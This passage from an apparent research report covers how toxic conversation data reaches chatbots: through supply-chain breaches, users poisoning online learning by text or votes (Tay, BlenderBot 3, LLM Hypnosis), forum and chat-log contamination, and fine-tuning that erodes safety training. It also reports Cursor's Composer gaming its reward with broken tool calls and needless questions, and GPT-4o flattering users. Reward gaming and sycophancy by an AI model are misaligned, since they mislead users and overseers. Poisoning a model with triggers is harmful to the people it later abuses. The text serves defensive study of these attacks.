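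The reports describe stolen data and don't mention any changes to the training data. The attackers changed LiteLLM's code, but that doesn't mean they changed the conversations that Mercor sold. Still, the attack was designed to collect login credentials, and some credentials let their holder change files as well as read them. As after the break-in at Hugging Face, a client with earlier copies could compare them with the current files, but would have to check a sample of any new delivery because there would be no earlier copy of it.

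The responses to the breach also gave buyers little information about the data. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* reported that Meta had paused its work with Mercor. The pause protects Meta from problems in future deliveries but not in earlier ones. By late April, Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits over the exposure and use of workers' personal information, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). Mercor disputes them. Even if the workers win, clients may not learn from the judgments whether any conversations were altered.

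Commercial success is no better guide. In *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, Dina (2026) reported in July that Mercor had lost Meta's business because of the breach but was in talks to double its valuation.

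## Learning from users after release

In online learning, the developer fine-tunes a released chatbot on its conversations with users and then releases the updated version. Users talk to that version, and the cycle can repeat for as long as the chatbot is in use.

In a hypothetical conversation, a chatbot says it loves baking, and a user replies that nobody would eat anything it made. Training then uses the chatbot's remark as the context and the user's insult as the response to learn. After the next update, the chatbot is slightly more likely to insult users who mention their own baking.

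Hal has less control than someone who publishes a whole dataset, because he can't write the chatbot's turns or change other people's conversations. But he writes the side that the model learns from, and once the update is out he can talk to the chatbot to see whether his insults had any effect.

Weeks and colleagues distinguish private chats from open forums, where several people talk to the chatbot in the same thread. In a private chat, Hal's insults reach other people only through the chatbot's next update. In a shared thread, other users can see what he writes and report it. But if he has planted a trigger, he can also use it himself to make the chatbot abuse the others in the thread.

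### Why the user's turns become the targets

Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, built an early chatbot of this kind, which they called "self-feeding". They first trained it on 20,000 to 131,000 examples of people chatting with each other, then trained it further on its conversations with paid workers. They measured progress by how often it picked the real next reply from 20 candidates.

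| Added to 20,000 examples of people chatting | Correct replies picked |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.3% |
| 60,000 user turns | 35.4% |
| About 33,000 of the chatbot's own turns | 19.3% |
| About 32,000 of its own turns that users seemed happy with | 22.7% |

Training the chatbot on its own turns made it much worse, even when the team kept only the turns that users had responded well to. With 131,000 starting examples, adding the chatbot's own turns also lowered its score, from 44.7% to 39.0%. A developer who wants a chatbot to learn by imitation therefore has good reason to train it on users' turns, including those of hostile users.

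Hancock and colleagues filtered the user turns for satisfaction instead of toxicity. A classifier estimated from each turn whether the user was happy with the conversation. If so, the turn became a training target. If not, the chatbot apologised and asked what it should have said, and the user's answer became an example for a related task, predicting users' feedback.

This filter would probably stop many insults, because someone who insults a chatbot usually sounds dissatisfied. But the chatbot would then ask that same person for a better reply. The team neither inspected nor cleaned these answers, and 20,000 of them improved the chatbot about as much as 60,000 ordinary user turns. Abusive answers may therefore also be an efficient way to teach a model abuse, though nobody tested that. The 2019 chatbot couldn't have repeated a new insult, because it chose its replies from a fixed list of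 friendly sentences. Current chatbots lack this accidental safeguard because they compose their own replies.

Weeks and colleagues measured the effect of only one round of training, so the effect of many rounds is an open question. The damage might grow in later rounds without any further effort from the adversary, because a chatbot that has learned to insult people will provoke honest users into angry answers, which are also user turns.

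### What Tay shows about learning

Tay is the usual example of users teaching a chatbot to be toxic. Microsoft released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and apologised two days later (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). By then the company had taken Tay offline for posting racist and sexist messages.

Microsoft attributed Tay's behaviour to hostile users. It apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and said it would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent. A spokesperson quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills".

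The evidence that Tay learned from its users is weaker. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, Microsoft built Tay for research on "conversational training" and promised on Tay's website that it would get smarter the more people chatted with it, "so the experience can be more personalized for you". That could mean that every conversation changed a shared model, or that Tay remembered a few facts about each person.

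Tay could post offensive text without having learned it from users. Neowin reported that users could tell Tay to repeat their words, and some of the most hateful posts came about that way. Tay also answered questions on taboo subjects, which a model can do badly even without hostile training. People then shared the posts without the messages that had prompted them, so readers couldn't tell whether Tay had composed or repeated them.

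eWeek describes Tay as first parroting users and later generating offensive posts of its own. That order is what learning would look like, but it is also what would happen if users simply moved on to other ways of provoking it. To separate the two, someone would need Tay's logs, and would have to check whether people who wrote nothing hostile received more abuse as the day went on.

Weeks and colleagues treat Tay as a real case of toxicity injected through online learning, but note that the incident gave outsiders little technical information. Their reading is plausible, but Tay is safer evidence of how quickly hostile users turn up than of how quickly a chatbot learns from them. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft took Tay offline but accidentally released it again on 30 March while testing it, and it posted about drugs.

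### Telling trolls from helpful users

Six years later, Meta released BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot meant to improve through conversations with the public. In a set of these conversations, crowdworkers rated 31% of the human messages as poor quality. They rated 42% of those, or about 13% of all the human messages, as rude or inappropriate. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) asked whether a developer could learn from the helpful users and ignore the trolls.

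In their main test, they trained a small classifier, rather than a chatbot, to recognise unsafe messages. The training data was about 200 messages that simulated users had labelled safe or unsafe, about ten from each user. Half of the users were trolls. An ordinary troll gave the wrong label 80% of the time. A "gaslight" troll wrote only unsafe messages, worded to be hard to recognise, and labelled them all safe.

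The team trained the classifier on part of the data, used it to predict the labels of the rest, and flagged a label as suspicious if it differed from the prediction. The table gives the finished classifier's error rate.

| What the team removed before training | Ordinary trolls | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 21% |
| Suspicious messages | 19% | 31% |
| All messages from suspicious users | 23% | 38% |
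| Suspicious users, then suspicious messages from everyone else | 12% | 28% |
| Exactly the troll data, known in advance | 8% | 5% |

Judging users as well as messages clearly helped against ordinary trolls, because a troll tends to misbehave more than once. When there were no trolls, it raised the error rate only from 4% to 5%. Against gaslight trolls, every method in the table that had to guess did worse than doing nothing.

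That failure matters more for online learning than the success does. Chatbot users don't label their messages, so a developer who trains on them treats each one as acceptable by default. Ju and colleagues point out that this makes real trolling resemble the gaslight case.

They then tried a softer method on 527 real messages from 81 BlenderBot 3 conversations. It scores a message $x$ by combining its own trustworthiness with that of the user's other messages:

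$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\, g(\text{the user's other messages})$$

$f$ comes from a ready-made safety classifier, $g$ is the average of $f$ over the user's other messages, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, a borderline message that scores 0.6 on its own drops to 0.4 when the user's other messages average 0.2. Combining the scores identified low-quality messages more accurately than scoring each message alone. The result is encouraging, but the sample is small and comes from users in the United States, and the team didn't retrain a chatbot on the cleaned data.

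### Learning from votes

Many chatbots let users mark a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A developer can train on these votes much as it would on preference labels from outside suppliers, but anyone with an account can vote.

| | Learning from words | Learning from votes |
|---|---|---|
| The user supplies | A reply to imitate | A judgement of the chatbot's reply |
| The target text comes from | The user | The chatbot |
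| A hostile user can | Write an insult | Reward a bad reply or punish a good one |
| A toxicity filter can catch it if | It recognises the insult | The chatbot's reply was itself toxic |

A toxicity filter can't detect a malicious thumbs-down on a kind reply because, like a reversed label, the vote contains no toxic text. Votes still seem safer in that users can't write the chatbot's replies, so an adversary who wants more insults must first get the chatbot to produce one.

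In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested how far votes alone can change a model. They simulated an adversarial user who could only write prompts and vote on the answers. This user prompted the model so that it sometimes gave false answers, and upvoted those. The team then trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on these votes mixed with ordinary feedback, and asked it questions without the adversary's prompts.

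When 200 of 2,000 examples were hostile, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal in 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. It chose false financial news about 81% of the time, up from 34%. With only 100 hostile examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, it still chose the false news 73% of the time. As in Souly and colleagues' experiments, the number of hostile examples mattered more than their share.

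The results were much weaker when the model had to write its own answers. It used an insecure coding pattern in 60% of its programs, but it didn't repeat the false facts in the standard tests, which included up to 2,000 hostile examples. It repeated those facts 16% of the time when there were 5,000 hostile examples, half of the data. Hillel and colleagues suggest that votes can more easily strengthen what the model already does than teach it something new. Training with direct preference optimization also had a smaller effect, with a reported 11% on the multiple-choice questions.

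None of these experiments involved toxic replies, and the team simulated the votes instead of casting them on a commercial service. If their explanation is right, the main risk is that votes could strengthen a weakness the chatbot already has, such as a habit of agreeing with users, rather than introduce a new one.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made ChatGPT too eager to please. The company withdrew it later that month. Nobody appears to have attacked the model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

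Some of these replies would count as toxic despite their friendly wording, though the training data needn't have contained anything a moderator would remove. One of the changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one, and OpenAI believes this probably amplified the shift toward agreeable answers.

The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each apparently beneficial, had together weakened the main reward signal that kept flattery in check. The case shows how feedback from honest users can be part of the problem, but OpenAI didn't publish a test that isolated the effect of the votes, so it's unclear whether votes alone can cause it.

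This kind of flattery is hard to defend against because no single vote was bad. A person who rewards a comforting answer is giving an honest opinion, and banning them for it would be absurd. Methods for finding trolls flag users who behave unlike everyone else, but here ordinary users' preferences pushed the model towards flattery.

OpenAI's tests before release also failed to catch the problem. The new version did well in automated evaluations, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and relied on the evaluation and trial results. A trial that asks users which version they prefer has the same bias as training on their votes, so it couldn't have served as an independent check.

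### Which chatbots learn from their users

Training on conversations is now normal for consumer chatbots. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, says that OpenAI trains ChatGPT further on people's conversations unless they opt out. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* lists training as on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts, and off by default for business and education plans and for developers who use its API.

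ConductAtlas (2026), a service that monitors AI companies' policies, found in April that Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Character.AI also train on user data. Anthropic's Claude has moved toward doing so too. In 2024 it didn't train on users' requests by default, while xAI's Grok did, according to ABC News' *One Tech Tip*. By July 2026, *Stop ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Claude and other AI chatbots* (Jha, 2026) listed Claude among the chatbots whose users can opt out. Tom's Guide compared six chatbots and found no common standard and, in some cases, no meaningful way to opt out.

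These policies show that companies may train on conversations, but not how they do it. A company might train its model to imitate users' turns, learn from their votes, or have staff write better answers to their questions. Imitating users makes little sense for an assistant, because users mostly ask questions and the assistant mostly answers them. Hancock and colleagues were already unsure whether user turns would help a chatbot whose role differs from the user's. Imitation suits companions and role-playing characters better, so Character.AI's policy of training on all conversations deserves more attention, although ConductAtlas doesn't report which turns the company uses.

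Companies seldom publish how often they retrain. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but it didn't specify how recent the conversations used for each update were. Cursor, which makes a code editor, writes that most providers release a new model every few months.

Cursor is the clearest example of continuous learning. Its Tab feature, which suggests the programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions people accept. The company releases new versions of the Tab model throughout the day. It updates Composer, a model for longer programming tasks, in a similar way, with a new version every five hours, according to a summary on daily.dev.

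Composer also learned to score well without doing better work. It made broken tool requests, which avoided a penalty, and put off risky edits by asking unnecessary questions. Cursor says it caught one of these problems through monitoring and changed the reward. Composer's feedback comes from accepted and rejected code edits, which leave little room for insults, but a companion chatbot trained this quickly on users' reactions could pick up a bad habit within hours.

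Opting out can make the remaining data worse. If 1% of conversations are hostile and half of the honest users opt out while all the hostile users stay, the hostile share rises to about 2%. Votes may be even more vulnerable to manipulation, because an adversary has to outnumber only the people who vote.

### Defences that use accounts and timing

Unlike someone scraping a forum, a developer that trains a chatbot on its users' messages has the advantage of knowing which account wrote each message and deciding when the model learns from it.

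The simplest way to use account records is to cap the number of pairs each account can contribute. With a cap of 10 and a training set of 60,000 pairs, one account can supply at most 0.017% of the data. An adversary would need 60 accounts to supply 1%, but only five to supply the 50 examples that are sometimes enough to plant a trigger. The cap should cover the account's whole history, because a weekly cap of 10 would allow 520 pairs a year.

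A per-account cap works only if accounts are hard to create, since otherwise an adversary can register more of them. Troll detection has a similar weakness. Someone who spreads messages across many accounts leaves few on each, so the user's record adds little to what the message itself shows. Requiring a verified phone number or a payment strengthens both defences but excludes honest people who want to stay anonymous.

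Differential privacy turns the idea of a cap into a guarantee. Developers usually apply it to protect people's secrets, but it also limits what one person can teach a model. In each training step, the developer limits how far any one user's data can move the model and then adds random noise. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ only in whether they include one user's conversations, and let $M$ be the training process. For any set $S$ of possible finished models, the guarantee is

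$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S) + \delta$$

where $\delta$ is a very small number and a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection. Take $S$ to be the models that insult people who mention baking, and suppose training without Hal would produce one 1% of the time. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, including Hal can raise that to at most about 2.7%.

The guarantee covers one account. For $k$ accounts, $\varepsilon$ becomes $k\varepsilon$. With five accounts, the factor $e^5$ is about 148, so the limit in this example exceeds 100% and has no effect. A developer can choose a smaller $\varepsilon$, but that requires more users or more noise, and noise makes the chatbot worse. Neither Ju and colleagues nor Hillel and colleagues tested this defence. The defence also does nothing about a preference that millions of users share, because removing any one user would hardly change the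 outcome.

Waiting before training on users' conversations gives the developer time to find hostile accounts. The delay seems to do little harm when the model imitates user turns, since Hancock and colleagues found that recent turns were no more useful than old ones. Recent answers to the chatbot's request for feedback were slightly more useful, by 0.4 percentage points. Waiting only helps if a fake account can be detected before the period ends. Other users may report it in an open forum, but nobody else sees the messages in a private chat, so the developer has to rely on its own checks, and a patient adversary can behave well during the wait.

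Rollback means returning to an earlier version after something goes wrong. OpenAI first changed GPT-4o's standing instructions to reduce the damage, then took about 24 hours to restore the previous version. The developer has to keep old versions and a list of the data used to train each one. A new version every five hours produces about 34 candidates in a week. If the fault persists once it appears, the developer can find the first bad version in about six tests by testing the middle version and halving the range each time.

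Restoring an older version of the model works no matter how many fake accounts there were. But if the developer resumes training without removing the toxic conversations, the model will learn from them again, and a list of suspicious accounts may not be enough to find them all.

Rollback also depends on noticing the harm. To detect it, a developer can keep a frozen model that never learns from users, give it and each updated model the same test contexts, and compare how often their responses are toxic. Comparing each version only with the previous one can miss a slow change. A rise of 0.2 percentage points a week is too small to detect reliably with 1,000 contexts, but after half a year it adds up to about five points, which a comparison with the frozen model would reveal.

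The tests have to include toxic contexts and people in distress, but they will still miss a trigger that the developer doesn't know about. Fake accounts can affect the comparison if users vote on which model is better, but not if the developer writes the tests and scores the answers itself.

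## Toxic data that nobody planted

People insult each other online, so a developer who collects online conversations to train a chatbot also collects insults, even if no adversary is involved. This incidental contamination is probably the most common way for toxic pairs to get into a dataset, given how few attacks have been confirmed.

The people who wrote this material had no reason to adapt it to a developer's filter, so the filter's error rate on ordinary abuse is a fair guide to how it will perform on this material, as it is for a careless supplier's data. However, some writers may have disguised their words to get past a forum's moderators. *Is it a Qoincidence?* (2020), a study of the forum site Voat, warns that misspellings can make a classifier miss toxic posts.

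Toxic data that nobody planted is more varied than data planted with a trigger. *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (Kumar, Hancock and colleagues, 2022) covers 18 months of comments and estimates that 63% of the toxic ones were insults, 14% were attacks on someone's identity and 5.5% were threats of violence.

Toxic comments also come from many people. Only 3.1% of Reddit accounts posted anything that Kumar and colleagues counted as toxic, but those accounts wrote a third of all comments. A developer who excluded them would lose all that text, most of it harmless. Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*, used a less strict definition on eight platforms and found that most active users had written at least one toxic comment. So looking for a few hostile accounts, which helps against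 trolls in online learning, is much less useful here.

### Toxic shares on forums

Most studies of forums use Perspective, a classifier from Google that scores a text from 0 to 1 according to how likely a reader is to find it toxic. Perspective also has a "severe toxicity" score, which reacts less to friendly swearing. Researchers choose the cutoff above which a comment counts as toxic.

The highest figures come from Voat and 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, /pol/, where users post anonymously and moderators do very little. Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues (2020) released 134.5 million posts from /pol/ with their Perspective scores in *Raiders of the Lost Kek*.

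| Source | What counted as toxic | Toxic share |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 2020–2021 (Kumar and colleagues) | Severe toxicity above 0.8, from accounts that had scored above 0.9 at least once | 0.8% |
| Reddit, five topics, 2018–2022 (Avalle and colleagues) | Toxicity above 0.6 | 1% (science) to 9% (news) |
| Voat, three topics, 2013–2020 (Avalle and colleagues) | Toxicity above 0.6 | 10% to 19% |
| Voat, general discussion (*Is it a Qoincidence?*) | Toxicity above 0.5 | 39.9% |
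| 4chan /pol/, 2016–2019 (Papasavva and colleagues) | Toxicity above 0.5 | 37% |
| The same posts | Severe toxicity above 0.5 | 27% |

Much of the gap between /pol/ and Reddit, where /pol/ measures about 46 times as toxic, comes from the way the teams measured. When Kumar and colleagues lowered their threshold from 0.8 to 0.5, the toxic share of Reddit rose from 0.8% to 3.9%. At 0.9 it was 0.09%. They chose a strict threshold to avoid false alarms, and left out adult communities and any comment shorter than 15 or longer than 300 characters. The two Voat figures differ by a factor of two or more, although both come from Perspective and the thresholds are only 0.1 apart. The choice of topics probably explains some of that difference.

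*Why So Toxic?* (Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues, 2022) allows a fairer comparison because it scored comments from both sites with the same threshold of 0.5 and kept only those of 5 to 20 words. Its figures imply that 28% of the /pol/ posts were toxic, roughly twice the share in four Reddit communities about films, politics, world news and funny posts (13% to 18%). The 28% is well below the 37% that Papasavva and colleagues reported for the same collection of /pol/ posts, probably because of the length limit.

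For a developer, the differences between topics matter more than a site's average. If the toxic share of the pairs matches the toxic share of the comments, 60,000 pairs from Reddit's science discussions would include about 600 toxic responses, and 60,000 from its news discussions about 5,400. Even the smaller number is about as high as the lowest dose that Weeks and colleagues tested, which was enough to make their chatbots respond abusively to some abusive messages. The comparison is rough because Perspective flags some harmless comments and, since it scores each comment alone, misses replies that are toxic only in context.

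Avalle and colleagues found that longer conversations had a higher share of toxic comments on almost every platform and topic, so long threads need extra care. Cutting off the last comments won't fix the problem, because toxicity didn't build up towards the end of a thread.

### Toxic shares in chat logs

Developers can also fine-tune on published records of people talking to chatbots. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) collected about a million conversations by offering free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish them. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations with 25 models from a website where people try out and compare chatbots. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 142,808 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude had chosen to share publicly.

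The table gives the percentage of turns that two classifiers flagged. OpenAI's moderation tool applies its own threshold. Detoxify is an openly available classifier, and both teams that used it set its threshold at 0.1. Zhao and colleagues measured all the datasets except ShareChat, and used a random sample of 1,000 for LMSYS-Chat-1M.

| Dataset | User turns, OpenAI | Chatbot turns, OpenAI | User turns, Detoxify | Chatbot turns, Detoxify |
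|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 6.05% | 5.18% | 8.12% | 3.91% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 3.08% | 4.12% | – | – |
| ShareChat | 2.9% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| Open Assistant | 0.53% | 0.45% | – | – |
| ShareGPT | 0.16% | 0.28% | – | – |
| Alpaca | 0.01% | 0.02% | – | – |
| Dolly | 0.00% | 0.04% | – | – |

The last two datasets are nearly clean because nobody collected them from the public. A model generated Alpaca's requests, and experts wrote Dolly's.

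The classifiers often disagree. At least one of them flagged 10.46% of WildChat's user turns, but both flagged only 3.73%. Zhao and colleagues checked examples that only one classifier had caught and found that most were toxic, so either classifier alone undercounts toxic turns. Zheng and colleagues also warn that OpenAI's tool may miss a lot. The updated tool scored 0.36 on a measure of accuracy, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4, on a deliberately hard set of messages that an earlier version had missed.

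The toxicity rate also depends on whether turns or conversations are counted. Zheng and colleagues report that 5% of their conversations contain a flagged message, while the table gives 3% to 4% of turns for the same dataset. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) ran two detectors on the dataset's English conversations. At least one detector flagged 4.96% of user turns and 6.82% of conversations.

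Flagged turns in chat logs also differ from flagged comments on forums. In WildChat, 88.5% of the toxic user turns were sexual. Zeng and colleagues looked at turns that OpenAI's tool had flagged for harassment or hate but that contained none of the insults and threats on their own list. Only 8% of these were aimed at the chatbot, and most of the others asked it for something toxic, such as a racist joke. After correcting for false alarms, they estimate that users mistreated the chatbot in 0.9% of turns, a figure that includes attempts to pressure it into breaking its rules.

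Whether such a request does harm in fine-tuning depends on the chatbot's reply. If a developer trains only on assistant turns, a racist request followed by a refusal is a useful example, but a filter that discards every conversation with a flagged turn would remove it. If the chatbot complied, the exchange trains the new model to comply with similar requests.

The amount of toxic data therefore depends heavily on which model people are talking to. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, about 22% of conversations with Vicuna-33B (6,721 of 31,111), an openly available model without much safety training, contained a flagged reply. For Llama-2-13B-chat, the share was 0.2% (53 of 29,971). The models' behaviour explains only part of this difference, because users also sent them different requests. Zeng and colleagues found that hostility in users' first messages, before the model had replied, varied far more between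 models than hostility later on.

Some of this contamination is easy to remove because it is repeated. One prompt for getting around ChatGPT's rules appears 3,903 times in WildChat and came from only 211 users. In the English part of LMSYS-Chat-1M, 37% of flagged turns exactly repeated an earlier flagged turn. Deleting duplicates would remove much of this material but few forum insults, which people mostly word differently each time.

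### Learning to agree

Toxic comments also affect the replies people write to them. For *Just Say No* (2021), Baheti, Sap and colleagues paid crowd workers to label 2,000 Reddit threads, half of them chosen because a classifier rated the last comment as offensive. Of the human replies to offensive comments, 42% agreed with the comment, compared with 13% of replies to safe comments. The researchers suspect that people who disagree with an offensive comment often don't reply. A dataset made from such threads therefore contains many pairs in which agreement appears to be the right response to prejudice.

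Chatbots had the same tendency. DialoGPT, trained on 147 million Reddit threads, and the much larger GPT-3 were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one. DialoGPT's developers had removed threads that contained offensive phrases, but the model still produced offensive replies. Only 3% of these contained profanity, compared with 66% of Reddit users' offensive replies.

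This similarity alone doesn't prove that the chatbots copied Reddit's users, since something else could make a model agree with people. A further experiment makes the case for copying more convincing. The team retrained DialoGPT on different selections of Reddit replies, tested each version on 500 offensive threads, and used classifiers to count the results.

| Further training | Offensive replies | Replies that agree |
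|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 13.8% |
| Replies classed as safe | 16.0% | 18.4% |
| Replies classed as safe and neutral | 18.2% | 9.0% |

Selecting for safe wording nearly halved the offensive replies but made the chatbot agree more often. The team's classifier for agreement was weak, so the exact figures are uncertain, but human judges found a similar pattern. Of the four chatbots they compared, BlenderBot was the least offensive and the most likely to agree. The *Optimus* results also fit this pattern, with BlenderBot learning few insults but readily learning to agree with toxic remarks. A developer who cleans forum data with an ordinary toxicity filter may end up with a polite chatbot that endorses prejudice.

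### Toxic replies to harmless remarks

Si and colleagues asked whether chatbots also turn toxic without provocation. They gave two chatbots, a small BlenderBot and a larger TwitterBot, a million comments from /pol/ and a million from each of the Reddit communities, and scored every reply with Perspective.

Of all BlenderBot's exchanges on /pol/, 5.21% paired a non-toxic query with a toxic reply. The paper describes this figure as the share of toxic responses that came from non-toxic queries, but it belongs to a row of four categories that add up to 100% of all pairs, including those with harmless replies. Developers can calculate the rates they would want from the same row.

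| | BlenderBot, /pol/ | TwitterBot, /pol/ | BlenderBot, Reddit politics | TwitterBot, Reddit politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic comment with toxic reply, as a share of all pairs | 5.2% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Toxic share of replies to non-toxic comments | 7.3% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| Toxic share of replies to toxic comments | 11.3% | 15.3% | 6.5% | 13.1% |
| Share of toxic replies that followed a non-toxic comment | 62% | 38% | 48% | 41% |

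Toxic comments were more likely to draw a toxic reply in every case, but non-toxic comments were so much more common that they still drew a large part of the toxic replies. A comment counted as non-toxic if it scored below 0.5, and a politely worded racist insinuation from /pol/ could score that low. Many of the comments that set off toxic replies were about race, gender or politics. The team didn't retrain either chatbot on cleaner data, so the study can't show which conversations made them toxic.

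Those chatbots are now outdated, and the most comparable recent study is *ShareChat*, whose logs run to October 2025. Yan and colleagues found that toxicity in users' messages correlated with toxicity in the chatbots' replies on all five platforms, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.66. They don't report how often a harmless message received a toxic reply, and some of the correlation probably comes from chatbots giving users the toxic content they asked for. *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) found that creative writing requests could produce twice as much toxicity as requests for information. So a 3.2% rate of flagged replies doesn't mean that current chatbots insult users in 3% of their replies.

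### Lee Luda and GPT-4chan

Scatter Lab, a South Korean company, released a chatbot called Lee Luda in December 2020. The company had built it from private messages that people had submitted to its other apps, one of which analysed couples' conversations for signs of affection. Scatter Lab withdrew Luda within weeks, according to Si and colleagues because of hateful speech and sexual discrimination. South Korea's privacy regulator later fined the company for misusing the messages.

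Luda's toxicity is easier to trace than Tay's. According to the regulator, Luda chose its replies from a store of about 100 million sentences that women in their twenties had written. Hostile users could steer it towards a subject, but the words came from the private messages. Nobody had written those messages to affect a chatbot. Private messages lack the reports, deletions and votes that a developer can use to clean up forum data. A cruel joke between partners may hurt neither of them but still be toxic when a chatbot repeats it to a stranger.

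GPT-4chan is harder to classify. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, fine-tuned the language model GPT-J on the /pol/ posts that Papasavva and colleagues had released. He then let the model post on the board, where users didn't know at first that a program was writing the posts.

The people who wrote those posts weren't trying to influence a model. Kilcher did choose the posts because they were toxic, but that wasn't quite poisoning either, because he was training his own model and knew what was in the data. It would have been poisoning if someone else had published the same posts as "everyday conversations" to harm whoever trained on them. If a developer had used GPT-4chan as a base model, the toxicity would have been there before fine-tuning began.

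### When harmless data weakens safety training

Fine-tuning can make a chatbot more harmful even if the data contains nothing toxic. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and further training on unrelated material can weaken this tendency to refuse.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary instruction data, including Alpaca and Dolly. After training on Alpaca, Llama gave harmful answers to roughly 16% of harmful requests, up from under 1%. Toxic examples are very unlikely to explain the increase, since OpenAI's tool flagged at most 0.04% of the turns in either dataset.

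*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) suggests that fine-tuning can weaken safety training because that training mostly changes the first few words of a response, such as the opening of a refusal. If fine-tuning teaches the model to start every answer helpfully, it can go on to complete a harmful one.

Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The Effect of Fine-Tuning on Language Model Toxicity*, found that even light fine-tuning on Dolly with LoRA could undo some of the developers' work on reducing toxicity in small Gemma, Llama and Phi models. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Do as I do (Safely)*, studied fine-tuning on tasks with clear right answers, such as multiple-choice questions. They found that the structure of the examples could make a model much more dangerous even when the data looked harmless. Adding safety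 examples in the same format as the task worked better than the existing remedies they compared it with.

A developer whose chatbot has become toxic needs to know whether the data or the fine-tuning itself is responsible. The developer can separate the two with a control run, fine-tuning the same base model again with the same settings and number of pairs, but on clean data that is otherwise as similar as possible. The developer then gives both chatbots and the unchanged base model the same test.

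Suppose the base model gives toxic replies to 1% of the test contexts, the chatbot trained on clean data to 6%, and the chatbot trained on the real data to 15%. Fine-tuning alone accounts for about 5 percentage points and toxic pairs for about 9, so removing those pairs would not bring the chatbot back to 1%. With 1,000 test contexts, chance could easily produce a 2-point gap between the two chatbots, but not a 9-point gap. Repeating each run with the data in a different random order would show how much the results vary between training runs.

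Cheruvu and colleagues made part of such a comparison and blamed the base models for the toxicity that remained after clean fine-tuning. But LLaMA-2-Chat had already been through safety training, and the harmless fine-tuning may also have contributed to the toxicity by weakening that training. Testing the model on the same contexts before fine-tuning would have helped to settle this.

The clean dataset is hard to make. If the developer filters the real data, any toxic pairs the filter misses will be in both runs, and the comparison will understate their effect. Filters also remove some harmless text, especially in certain dialects, so the two datasets may differ in more than toxicity. The developer could instead keep every context and replace only the toxic responses with decent ones. That keeps the subjects the same, but it also teaches the control chatbot to answer abuse well, which makes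 the toxic pairs look more damaging than they were.

The test has to cover both kinds of harm. Weakened safety training shows up mainly when someone asks for something harmful, while contamination from forums is more likely to cause insults, agreement with prejudice or callousness towards people in distress. A developer who tests the chatbot only with harmful requests could blame the fine-tuning and overlook what the chatbot learned from Reddit.

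## Mixed routes and what records of origin can prove

A control run can show that the training conversations made a chatbot toxic, but not where those conversations came from. Their origin is often hard to trace because a forum post may pass through several people or organizations before a developer trains on it.

### How one insult loses its history

Suppose Ines asks a gardening forum how to save her tomatoes, and a user called Rook replies that some people shouldn't be allowed near living things. A volunteer scrapes the forum, splits the threads into pairs of messages and shares them on a public repository as GardenTalk. Someone else merges GardenTalk with twenty other datasets to make EverydayHelp. A supplier downloads EverydayHelp, corrects the spelling and sells part of it to a developer as "customer conversations".

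| Step | What the file no longer shows | Who could still catch the insult |
|---|---|---|
| Scraping | Rook's other posts, the votes on the reply, any later deletion | The moderators before the scrape, or the volunteer by checking later whether the post is still online |
| Sharing as GardenTalk | The thread's address and date | The volunteer, or anyone who reads the dataset and reports the pair |
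| Merging into EverydayHelp | That the pair came from GardenTalk | The person who merges the datasets, who can still compare the pair with GardenTalk's latest version |
| Resale | That the text was ever public, and its original spelling | The supplier, or the developer by checking a sample |

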